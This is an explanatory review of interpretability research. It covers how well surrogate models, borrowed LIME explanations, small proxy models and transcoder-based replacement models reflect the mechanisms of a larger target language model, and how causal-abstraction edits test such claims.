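When both models are right, they agree more about the effects of deleting sentences than about how confident to be. This reverses the original comparison, but it doesn't show that models agree more on their reasons than on their answers. Keeping only correct answers of one kind makes the answer the same for every remaining question. It also narrows the range of the log-odds, which usually lowers a correlation even if the models are no less alike. Chlenski and colleagues now say that the two measures aren't on a common scale.

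An attribution fidelity of about 0.45 is low for explaining GPT-4o by studying Qwen. But prediction fidelity is still useful for choosing a surrogate. Its rank correlation with attribution fidelity was 0.94 across the 55 pairs, so the open model whose log-odds best match the target's will probably have the best-matching attributions too. Some of that correlation probably comes from the smallest Qwen model, which matched the others poorly on both measures.

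The effects of changing the instructions were much less similar across models than the effects of deleting evidence. On 400 ANLI questions, the study replaced the system prompt with ten alternatives and measured how each model's log-odds shifted. The average r² between models' shifts was only 0.09. Even for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, whose log-odds had an r² of 0.84, the r² between shifts was 0.10.

### Attention and other internal signals

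On BoolQ, the average attention that open models gave each sentence was strongly correlated between models, with a median r² of 0.904. But one model's attention explained only 0.2% of the variation in another's attributions, so someone who saw two models attending to the same sentences could easily, and wrongly, conclude that they used the evidence in the same way.

That 0.2% understates how informative attention is, because attention can't be negative, while an attribution is negative if the sentence pushed the model towards "false". The revised version therefore also compares attention with the attribution's absolute value. This raises r² to 0.199, or to 0.136 for passage sentences alone. So attention gives a little information about which sentences matter and almost none about which answer they favour.

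The size of the change in the surrogate's activations after a deletion was a better signal. Over all sentences, it explained only 11% of the variation in the size of another model's attributions, because deleting an instruction changes the activations a lot but the answer very little. For passage sentences, it explained 42.5%, or 39.8% after allowing for sentence length. This result weakens the first version's conclusion that no internal signal in the surrogate was good enough to support claims about a closed model, although it concerns only how much a sentence matters.

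### Prompts on which a surrogate can be trusted

A user can't judge from an average over thousands of prompts whether to trust the surrogate on a particular one. In a case study for the revised version, Chlenski and colleagues found a way to estimate this from the surrogate alone. They measured how strongly its answer depended on a single sentence of the passage, which they called the surrogate's *support*. They calculated it as the largest fall in the answer's log-odds when one sentence was deleted.

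On the third of BoolQ prompts where Qwen2.5-14B had the most support, the same sentence most influenced both it and GPT-4o 82% of the time, compared with 47% on the rest. On that top third, a sentence picked at random would match GPT-4o's most influential sentence 29% of the time, and the sentence sharing the most words with the question would match it 63% of the time. The other five hosted models gave similar results.

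Choosing the third of prompts on which Qwen was most confident in its answer didn't raise the match for any of the six hosted models, so confidence couldn't replace support as a way to choose prompts. A model can have high confidence in an answer that doesn't depend on any one sentence.

Hosted models agreed with each other on the top sentence 78% of the time on the same prompts, so the match wasn't specific to Qwen and its target. This resembles Stanton and colleagues' finding that students often match a different teacher almost as well as their own. On these prompts, most capable models probably find the one sentence that states the answer.

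That would also explain where the method fails. More than four fifths of the high-support prompts were ones Qwen answered "true". An answer of "false" often depends on something the passage doesn't mention, and deleting one sentence at a time can't reveal that. It also can't reveal reliance on a fact that the passage states twice, as in the earlier two-sentence example. When a hosted model got a high-support question wrong and Qwen got it right, the two models' top sentences matched only 40% to 49% of the time. The surrogate was therefore least useful for explaining mistakes, which are often what people most want explained.

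### Borrowing explanations from cheaper models

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) report much better results in *Revitalizing Black-Box Interpretability* for explanations derived from another model. A LIME explanation of one answer needs about 1,000 altered prompts, so explaining 50 of GPT-4o's answers takes 50,000 queries and costs over $100. To save money, they run the altered prompts through a cheap model instead, fit LIME's linear model to its outputs, and use the result to explain GPT-4o.

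Before doing this, they screen the cheap model twice. The first check happens once for each task. They take inputs on which both models give the same answer, make a borrowed explanation and one from the target itself, and measure how often each correctly predicts the target's answers to altered prompts. If these accuracies are q<sub>borrowed</sub> and q<sub>own</sub>, they calculate

$$d=q_{\text{borrowed}}-0.9\,q_{\text{own}}$$

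If the explanation borrowed from the cheap model is right 80% of the time and the target's own is right 88% of the time, d is 0.80 − (0.9 × 0.88), or 0.008, so the borrowed one just passes. Inputs are added one at a time until a 95% confidence interval for the average of d lies entirely above or below zero. The cheap model passes if the interval is above zero, and fails if it is below zero or still includes zero after 50 inputs.

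The second check happens for every new input. Both models answer the unaltered prompt, and if their answers differ, the user pays for an explanation from the target instead. On high-school chemistry questions, LIME explanations borrowed from Qwen2.5-7B predicted 58.6% of GPT-4o's answers to altered prompts, and 73.4% on the questions where the two models agreed.

Liu and colleagues tested 12 models with LIME and Kernel SHAP on sentiment analysis, exam questions and short factual answers. Of the cheap models that passed the first check, 98.9% reached the 90% standard. For GPT-4o, the average cost fell to 9.5% of the usual amount, including screening and inputs where the models disagreed. That figure counts a cheap model run on the user's own computer as free. With paid access to the best cheap model for each task, their results imply an average of about 13%. Savings were smallest on exam questions,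 because the models disagreed more often.

The reported "over 90% fidelity" is the accuracy of another model's explanations divided by the accuracy of the target's own. With LIME, explanations from Qwen2.5-7B predicted 80.8% of GPT-4o's answers to altered exam questions, and GPT-4o's own explanations predicted 88.0%, a ratio of 92%. But the 80.8% covers only questions on which the models agreed, while the 88.0% covers all of them. With Kernel SHAP on chemistry, explanations from 10 of the 11 other models scored higher than GPT-4o's own, probably because questions on which models agree are easier to explain. The first screening check avoids this problem by comparing both explanations on the same inputs.

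High accuracy could also just mean that the altered prompts rarely changed the target's answer. Comparing another model's explanations with the target's own doesn't rule this out, since it would raise accuracy for both.

### Shorter prompts and misleading examples

Liu and colleagues also used the borrowed explanations to cut worked examples from prompts, since each example adds to the cost of every query. For eight tasks, they removed the examples that a borrowed explanation ranked least important, while keeping GPT-4o at 90% or more of its original performance. They could remove 55% of the examples on average, compared with 60% using GPT-4o's own explanations.

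They describe this as 91.3% of what the target's own explanations achieved. However, deleting examples at random removed 46%, so most of the reduction was possible without explanations. The borrowed explanations achieved about two thirds of the improvement over random deletion that the target's own explanations did.

In the second use, the researchers added misleading examples to a prompt until GPT-4o's accuracy fell below 80%, then deleted every example with a negative score in the explanation. On PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, accuracy rose to 90.7% with borrowed explanations and 91.5% with GPT-4o's own, compared with 79.6% with random deletion. The gap between borrowed and own explanations was even smaller on the other two tasks.

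Both uses suit an imperfect explanation because the user can run the target model on the edited prompt and see whether it works. Someone who gives a customer another model's explanation as the reason for a decision has no such check.

### Whether the two results conflict

The two studies used some of the same models, including GPT-4o and Qwen2.5, but measured different things. Liu and colleagues checked whether an explanation borrowed from one model predicts another model's answers, and reported over 90% fidelity. Chlenski and colleagues checked whether the two models give each sentence the same weight, and reported a median of about 0.45.

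An explanation taken from a proxy model can correctly predict the target model's answers but misidentify which part of the prompt most affects them. Suppose the target's log-odds of "yes" are −1 + 4a + 2b, where a and b are 1 if sentences A and B are in the prompt and 0 if not. The proxy's log-odds are −1 + 2a + 4b. Both models answer yes if the prompt contains at least one of the sentences and no if it contains neither, so the proxy's explanation predicts every one of the target's answers. But it ranks B as more important than A, while A has the larger effect on the target.

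The choice of inputs also matters. Liu and colleagues discarded inputs on which the models disagreed, as well as cheap models that failed the screening. Chlenski and colleagues kept everything in their main results. Their median attribution fidelity rose from 0.451 to 0.586 when they included only questions both models got right. Screening therefore probably accounts for some, but not all, of the difference.

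The results are compatible. A screened cheap model can help predict how GPT-4o will answer altered versions of a prompt, but it is much less reliable for identifying which sentence GPT-4o relied on most. Liu and colleagues have published the models' outputs on all their altered prompts, so other researchers could test this directly by comparing the weights in explanations borrowed from cheap models with those in the target model's own explanations.

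### Small models that track large ones

A surrogate can help predict how some changes will affect a larger model even if it isn't good at the task itself. Khaddaj, Engstrom and Mądry (2025), in *Small-to-Large Generalization*, trained language models of several sizes on each of ten datasets, such as Wikipedia. They then measured each model's *loss* on six tests. Loss is lower when a model gives higher probability to the correct text.

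Models with 57 million weights closely tracked models with 760 million, although the smaller models took 175 times less compute to train. Data that lowered the smaller models' loss on a test generally lowered the larger models' loss too. This held even on some tests where the smaller models did no better than guessing, such as HellaSwag, which asks for the most plausible ending to a passage.

A model's loss can improve without any change in its accuracy. Suppose a small model gives the correct ending a probability of 0.20 and a wrong one 0.30. Better training data raises the probability of the correct ending to 0.24. The model still chooses the wrong ending, but its loss on that question has fallen from 1.61 to 1.43. If the same data also help a large model, both models' losses will fall together.

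The tracking was less reliable on two tests of factual questions, SQuAD and TriviaQA, especially for the smallest models. The correlations are also based on only ten sets of training data, and 760 million weights is very small for a language model today.

These results support claims about which training data will improve a larger model. In one test, Khaddaj and colleagues used small models to choose training data for the 760-million-weight model. The chosen data worked as well as data chosen with a full-size model, until the small model's training compute fell to a quarter of the large one's.

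They also used small image classifiers to estimate how much each training image affected a large classifier's predictions. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, estimates from classifiers even 1,000 times smaller had a rank correlation of 0.19 with the actual effects, compared with 0.21 for estimates from the large classifier itself. The smaller classifiers did almost as well, but as with the borrowed LIME explanations, a high ratio to the target's own score means little if that score is low.

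None of this shows that a small model can identify which part of a prompt led a large model to its answer. The training-data experiments compare models after retraining, while attributing an answer to part of a prompt involves one finished model and one prompt. The worst of the eleven surrogates in *Surrogate Fidelity* was the smallest Qwen model, which has 500 million weights and is about the size of the largest language model that Khaddaj and colleagues trained.

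## Replacement models that match outputs by a different mechanism

Researchers make a *replacement model* by copying the target model and swapping some of its components for more readable ones trained to imitate the originals. The result is much closer to the target than a separately trained model is. Someone who studies Qwen to learn about GPT-4o, for example, has to assume that the two models work alike. A replacement model has to match the target's activity at each layer as well as its final output, so it is a better guide to the target's mechanism than a surrogate fitted only to outputs, but it can still reach the same results in a different way.

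### Swapping out the MLP layers

Most language models alternate between attention layers, which move information between tokens, and *MLP layers*, which process the information at each token separately. An MLP layer consists of thousands of units called neurons. Many neurons respond to several unrelated things, which makes them hard to interpret.

In *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024) replaced MLP layers with *transcoders*. A transcoder takes the same input as an MLP layer and predicts the layer's output using a large set of features, only a few of which are active at once. It imitates a step of the computation, unlike a sparse autoencoder.

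Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, used *cross-layer* transcoders, in which a feature reads the activations at one layer and can contribute to the output of that MLP layer and every later one. If x<sup>ℓ</sup> stands for the activations at layer ℓ, the features' activity and the predicted MLP output are

$$a^{\ell}=\mathrm{JumpReLU}\bigl(W_{\text{enc}}^{\ell}x^{\ell}\bigr),\qquad \hat y^{\ell}=\sum_{k=1}^{\ell}W_{\text{dec}}^{k\to\ell}a^{k}$$

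JumpReLU sets every value below a threshold to zero. Training minimises the squared error of the predictions plus a penalty for active features. The largest transcoder for an 18-layer research model had 10 million features, of which about 88 were active at each token.

The features let researchers draw a graph of how the replacement model processes one prompt. Each arrow's strength is the activity of the feature it starts from times the weight of the connection, and the strengths of the arrows into a feature add up to its total input. The model completes the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". The graph shows paths from "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" to features that promote each word's first letter, and from those features to the output "DAG".

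### Agreement with and without error terms

The most direct check is to run the model with all its MLP layers replaced and see whether its most likely next token stays the same. For the 18-layer model, it did on 50% of prompts. Ameisen and colleagues restricted the test to tokens that the original model predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence, so agreement on ordinary text would probably be higher. Errors build up across layers because a small mistake in one changes the input to the next.

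Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) report a much higher figure in *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?*. They studied Qwen3 models in a system that extracts facts about a user, decides how to update its stored memories, and later answers questions from them. For the model with 0.6 billion weights, the replacement's top token matched the original's on 148 of 150 prompts (98.7%), with 50 prompts for each of the three operations, and the KL divergence was only 0.0004. The prompts were easier in one respect, because a third of them ended where the model had to choose between four commands, such as "add" and "delete".

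Either figure would mean something different if it included *error terms*, which are the gaps between each transcoder's output and the real MLP output. To study a single prompt, researchers usually measure these gaps on that prompt and add them back as constants. They also freeze the attention patterns and the factors that rescale the activations. With these changes, the replacement matches the target exactly on that prompt.

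This perfect agreement doesn't measure the quality of the transcoder. Suppose an MLP layer outputs 5 and the transcoder predicts 3. Adding the error term of 2 corrects the output to 5. A useless transcoder that always predicts 0 would have an error term of 5 and the same corrected output. The 50% match did not use error terms. Mao and colleagues don't say whether they used them, although a full correction would have given 100% agreement, apart from rounding.

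A corrected replacement is better judged by how much of the output depends on the error terms. Ameisen and colleagues therefore calculate the share of the influence on the output that traces back to the words of the prompt rather than to error terms. In one example, the share was 0.61 with a cross-layer transcoder and 0.37 with a separate transcoder for each layer. In another, a user scrambled the spelling of a request for malware, and the model refused it. Almost everything in the graph at the scrambled words was an error term, so the graph couldn't show what had led to the refusal.

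One replacement can match a model's outputs better than another while matching its internal activity less closely. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) kept only the most active neurons in each MLP layer and trained a simple linear correction for their output. The result had a lower KL divergence from the original model than transcoders did, but it reproduced the MLP outputs less accurately. They conclude that some of what transcoders learn doesn't affect the model's behaviour. However, their correction had an advantage because it was trained directly to lower KL divergence, while transcoders usually aren't.

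### Two ways to find the larger number

Even perfect agreement on every possible input leaves the mechanism open, as it did with the two sorting algorithms. One way to find the larger of two numbers, a and b, is to compare them and copy the larger. Another is to calculate

$$\frac{a+b+|a-b|}{2}$$

For 3 and 7, the formula gives (10 + 4)/2, which is 7. The two procedures agree on every pair of numbers.

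The first procedure stores which number is larger as an intermediate step, and the second stores the difference between the numbers. If someone changes the stored difference from 4 to 0, the second procedure outputs 5. The first can output only 3 or 7, even if someone changes its stored comparison. Changing an intermediate step therefore reveals a difference between the procedures that no choice of a and b can.

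A transcoder has to match its target after every layer, which limits how much their mechanisms can differ. *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (Olah, 2025) compares this to requiring two sorting programs to have the same memory contents after every step, which would probably force them to be the same program. But the paper also shows that a transcoder can use a different mechanism from its target within a single layer.

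The target in that experiment takes a list of numbers and returns their absolute values, treating each number separately. Two simple units per number are enough, one for positive values and one for negative. When Olah trained a transcoder on random lists, it learned almost exactly these units. Olah then made 5% of the training lists the same, with 1 in the first three places and 0 everywhere else, and the transcoder learned an extra feature that recognised this list and produced the whole answer at once.

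The target doesn't treat the repeated list differently from any other, so a researcher who read the transcoder's features would wrongly conclude that the target had memorised that list. The transcoder learned the extra feature because training penalises active features, and one feature for the whole list incurs a smaller penalty than three separate ones.

The difference appears when the input changes slightly. Suppose the extra feature adds the first three numbers, subtracts 2, and writes the result in all three places. For 1, 1 and 1, it correctly gives 1, 1 and 1. For 0.9, 1 and 1, it gives 0.9 three times, whereas only the first number of the target's output changes. Olah added a penalty for differences in how the two outputs respond to small input changes, and the memorised feature disappeared. Olah calls these results very preliminary, and doubts that a perfect match of this kind is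 desirable in real models, whose neurons may each serve several features.

### Skipped steps

A cross-layer transcoder can also leave out a step that the target model needs. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026) demonstrates this with a network whose weights were set by hand, so its mechanism was known. The network takes four true-or-false inputs, a, b, c and d. Its first layer computes whether a differs from b and whether c differs from d. Its second layer uses those results to compute whether both pairs differ.

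The transcoder reproduced both layers perfectly on all 16 possible inputs, but it never used a feature in the second layer. Instead, it learned a lookup table in the first layer, whose features detected particular combinations of inputs and wrote the final answer directly. In the real network, the answer depends on the first layer's results, and cutting the connection between the layers breaks the computation.

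The training penalty encourages this shortcut. It depends on how strongly each feature is active and on the overall length of its output weights. If two features each write to one layer with output weights of length 1, their lengths add up to 2. If a single feature writes to both layers instead, the overall length is √2, about 1.4, so the penalty is smaller when the transcoder writes the final answer early.

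Nobody knows the full mechanism of a real language model, so evidence from real models is indirect. In GPT-2, a small model from 2019, the cross-layer transcoder often had more than three times as many active features in the first layer as in later ones, while separate transcoders had similar numbers throughout. Ameisen and colleagues had already noticed a possible case in an analogy between capitals and countries. In the separate transcoders, features for Copenhagen and Denmark activated each other over several layers, but the cross-layer version had merged the Copenhagen features into the first layer.

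One reader of the paper's forum version objected that a skipped step matters only if it leads to wrong predictions on new inputs. The researchers replied that there are several ways to multiply two numbers that all give the right answer for any input. The objection seems right if the goal is only to forecast a model's answers, but finding out whether the model works through a maths problem or recalls the answer requires knowing the intermediate steps.

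### More than one explanation that fits

Sometimes researchers can't settle on one mechanism even with full access to the target. Méloux and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, searched small networks that had learned to tell whether two inputs differ. They found many circuits that did the task perfectly, and several valid interpretations of each circuit. Different algorithms could also pass strict causal tests.

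*Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) reports that reasonable choices about how to carry out an analysis can lead to different circuits for the same behaviour, and that these circuits aren't functionally interchangeable.

Transcoders vary between training runs too. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained transcoders of several sizes on one layer of Gemma 3 4B. Only 22,000 of the roughly one million features in the largest transcoder had a close match in a second run. Features that corresponded to single neurons in the target were much more likely to recur. Shabalin and Piotrowski write that only these features have a stable counterpart in the MLP layer. Their claim fits the smallest transcoder, where 7,600 of the 9,800 recurring features corresponded to neurons, better than the largest, where 10,500 of the 22,000 did.

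The formula and the comparison for finding the larger number predict different results when someone changes an intermediate step, so they can't both be correct. In other cases, two different descriptions can both be correct, as when one person describes a journey by its streets and another by its turns.

### Mechanisms missing from the replacement

*Understanding AI from the Inside* calls the question of whether a replacement has learned the target's mechanisms the *proxy fidelity problem*. A replacement can contain features and circuits that the target lacks, as with Olah's memorised list. It can also lack a mechanism that the target has, which is more worrying when researchers are looking for something dangerous. The survey warns that researchers who find no sign of deception in a replacement can conclude only that they didn't find it there.

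In the hand-built network, for example, the second layer combines the results of the first. The transcoder has no corresponding step, even though its reconstruction is perfect.

Mao and colleagues found no circuit for extracting facts or answering questions in the smallest Qwen model, and they claim that the MLP layers they traced contain none. They argue that the replacement model's 98.7% agreement with the original is too high for poor transcoders to explain the result. Switching off the ten main features for these two operations had almost no more effect than switching off random ones. But the model still recalled 54% of the facts and answered 34% of the questions correctly, so some mechanism in it must perform these operations. That mechanism may use many weak features or rely on attention.

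The method holds attention fixed, which leaves a large gap in its explanations. When Ameisen and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku a multiple-choice question about when the Second World War ended, the graph traced the answer "B" to a feature that marks the correct option. It didn't show how the model had worked out that 1945 was correct, because that happened through attention.

### Descriptions that identify without explaining

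Natural-language autoencoders, which didn't help readers predict the effects of prompt edits, have a similar problem. Their reconstruction score can reward a description that identifies an activation without explaining it. Šekrst and Geld illustrate this with an imagined two-part description. The first part says that the activation occurs with words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and the second says that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The network that rebuilds the activation from the description may need only the first part. If so, deleting the second part wouldn't change the score. Replacing it with a false claim would change the score only as far as the new wording changed the rebuilt activation, not because the claim was false.

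The method's creators tested how removing claims from a description affects the reconstruction. Removing a true claim about the prompt hurt the reconstruction more than removing a false one, and removing a false claim on a related topic hurt it more than removing an unrelated one. Šekrst and Geld say one would expect both results if the score rewards closeness to the original text rather than truth, since true claims are the closest on average. The test covered only claims about the prompt, not claims about what the model was doing with it.

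Some descriptions can be used to change the target model's output. In one experiment, researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the description of an activation at the end of a line of verse, converted both versions back into activations, and added the difference between them to the model's own activation. The model then ended the next line with "mouse" about half the time. This is good evidence that the activation affects the rhyme. It is weaker evidence for any further claim in the description, such as that the model believes or intends something, because instructions in the prompt could produce an activation with the same effect.

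Šekrst and Geld recommend reporting the two kinds of claim separately and marking claims about what an activation does as hypotheses until someone has tested them by changing the activation.

### Editing the target to test the replacement

The best reply to these objections is to use the replacement to predict the effect of an edit, then make that edit in the original model. Researchers at Anthropic did this when they asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The graph showed a feature for Texas leading to the answer "Austin". They suppressed that feature in the original model and added one for California, and the model answered "Sacramento".

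If the replacement had misrepresented the role of the Texas feature, the edit would probably have failed. Šekrst and Geld treat this experiment as the best available standard, but add that it reduces the dependence on the replacement without removing it, since the edited features still come from the transcoder.

Not every successful edit is informative. Suppose the graph shows that feature A activates B, which activates C. Ameisen and colleagues explain that the effect of A on B is almost guaranteed to appear in the original model, because it follows from the transcoder's weights once attention is frozen. To test the graph, researchers must check whether the change carries on to C and the output.

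To measure how often such predictions succeed, researchers switched off each feature in the graphs for 20 prompts and recorded the effects on later features in the original model. The size of the predicted influence had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the size of the actual effect. The correlation is encouraging, but it ignores whether each effect was an increase or a decrease.

A stricter test compared all the downstream effects of making the same change in both models. One layer later, the effects pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means identical directions. The effects differed more with each further layer, especially in size. In their case studies, Ameisen and colleagues often had to push features well beyond zero to change the output, and they usually chose the layer where the edit worked best. Those experiments are therefore much better evidence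 for the direction of an effect than for its size.

Even a successful edit can work for a different reason than the one researchers had in mind. *Planning or Improvisation?* (2026) tried to replicate the finding that Claude chooses a line's rhyme at the end of the previous line. It reproduced the original pattern of effects in smaller open models, but found no features for the planned word at the line break. It argues that reproducing the pattern does not show that the models use the same circuit.

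### Causal abstraction

*Causal abstraction* uses such edits as a systematic test. Researchers propose a simple algorithm and match each of its steps to some of the target's activations. They then run the target on two inputs, copy the activations for one step from the second run into the first, and check whether the output matches the algorithm's output after the same swap. This swap is called an *interchange intervention*.

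Suppose the target outputs the larger of two numbers, and researchers run it first on 3 and 7, then on 10 and 1. If it computes (a + b + |a − b|)/2, copying the stored difference of 9 from the second run into the first should make it output (3 + 7 + 9)/2, or 9.5. If it compares the numbers and copies the larger, the second run has stored that the first number is larger, so copying that result into the first run should make it output 3. Researchers can repeat this with many pairs of inputs and count how often each algorithm predicts the output.

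According to *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), the main benefits of testing an explanation as an algorithm are that the explanation can be proved wrong and has to predict the results of new interventions. The survey suggests using a replacement model as the algorithm in such a test, and also training replacement models to pass it.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives an example where editing the model rules out explanations that comparing outputs can't. Two components, A and B, each copy an input that is 0 or 1, and the model outputs 1 if either component is 1. A circuit containing only A always gives the right output, and so does one containing only B. Preferring the smaller circuit doesn't decide between them, because they are the same size. The table shows what happens when the input is 1.

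| | No edit | A set to 0 | B set to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Circuit with A only | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Circuit with B only | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Circuit with A and B | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Only the circuit with both components matches the target after every edit.

But editing one component at a time isn't always enough. If the target had a third component, C, that also copied the input, a circuit with only A and B would pass every test in which researchers changed one component. They would have to set both A and B to 0 to discover that C was missing from the circuit. A real model has far too many combinations of components to test every one, and some edits produce activations that would never occur in ordinary use.

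These tests also can't be run on a mechanism that is missing from the replacement, because the replacement has no feature for researchers to edit. They would have to look for the mechanism in the target itself.
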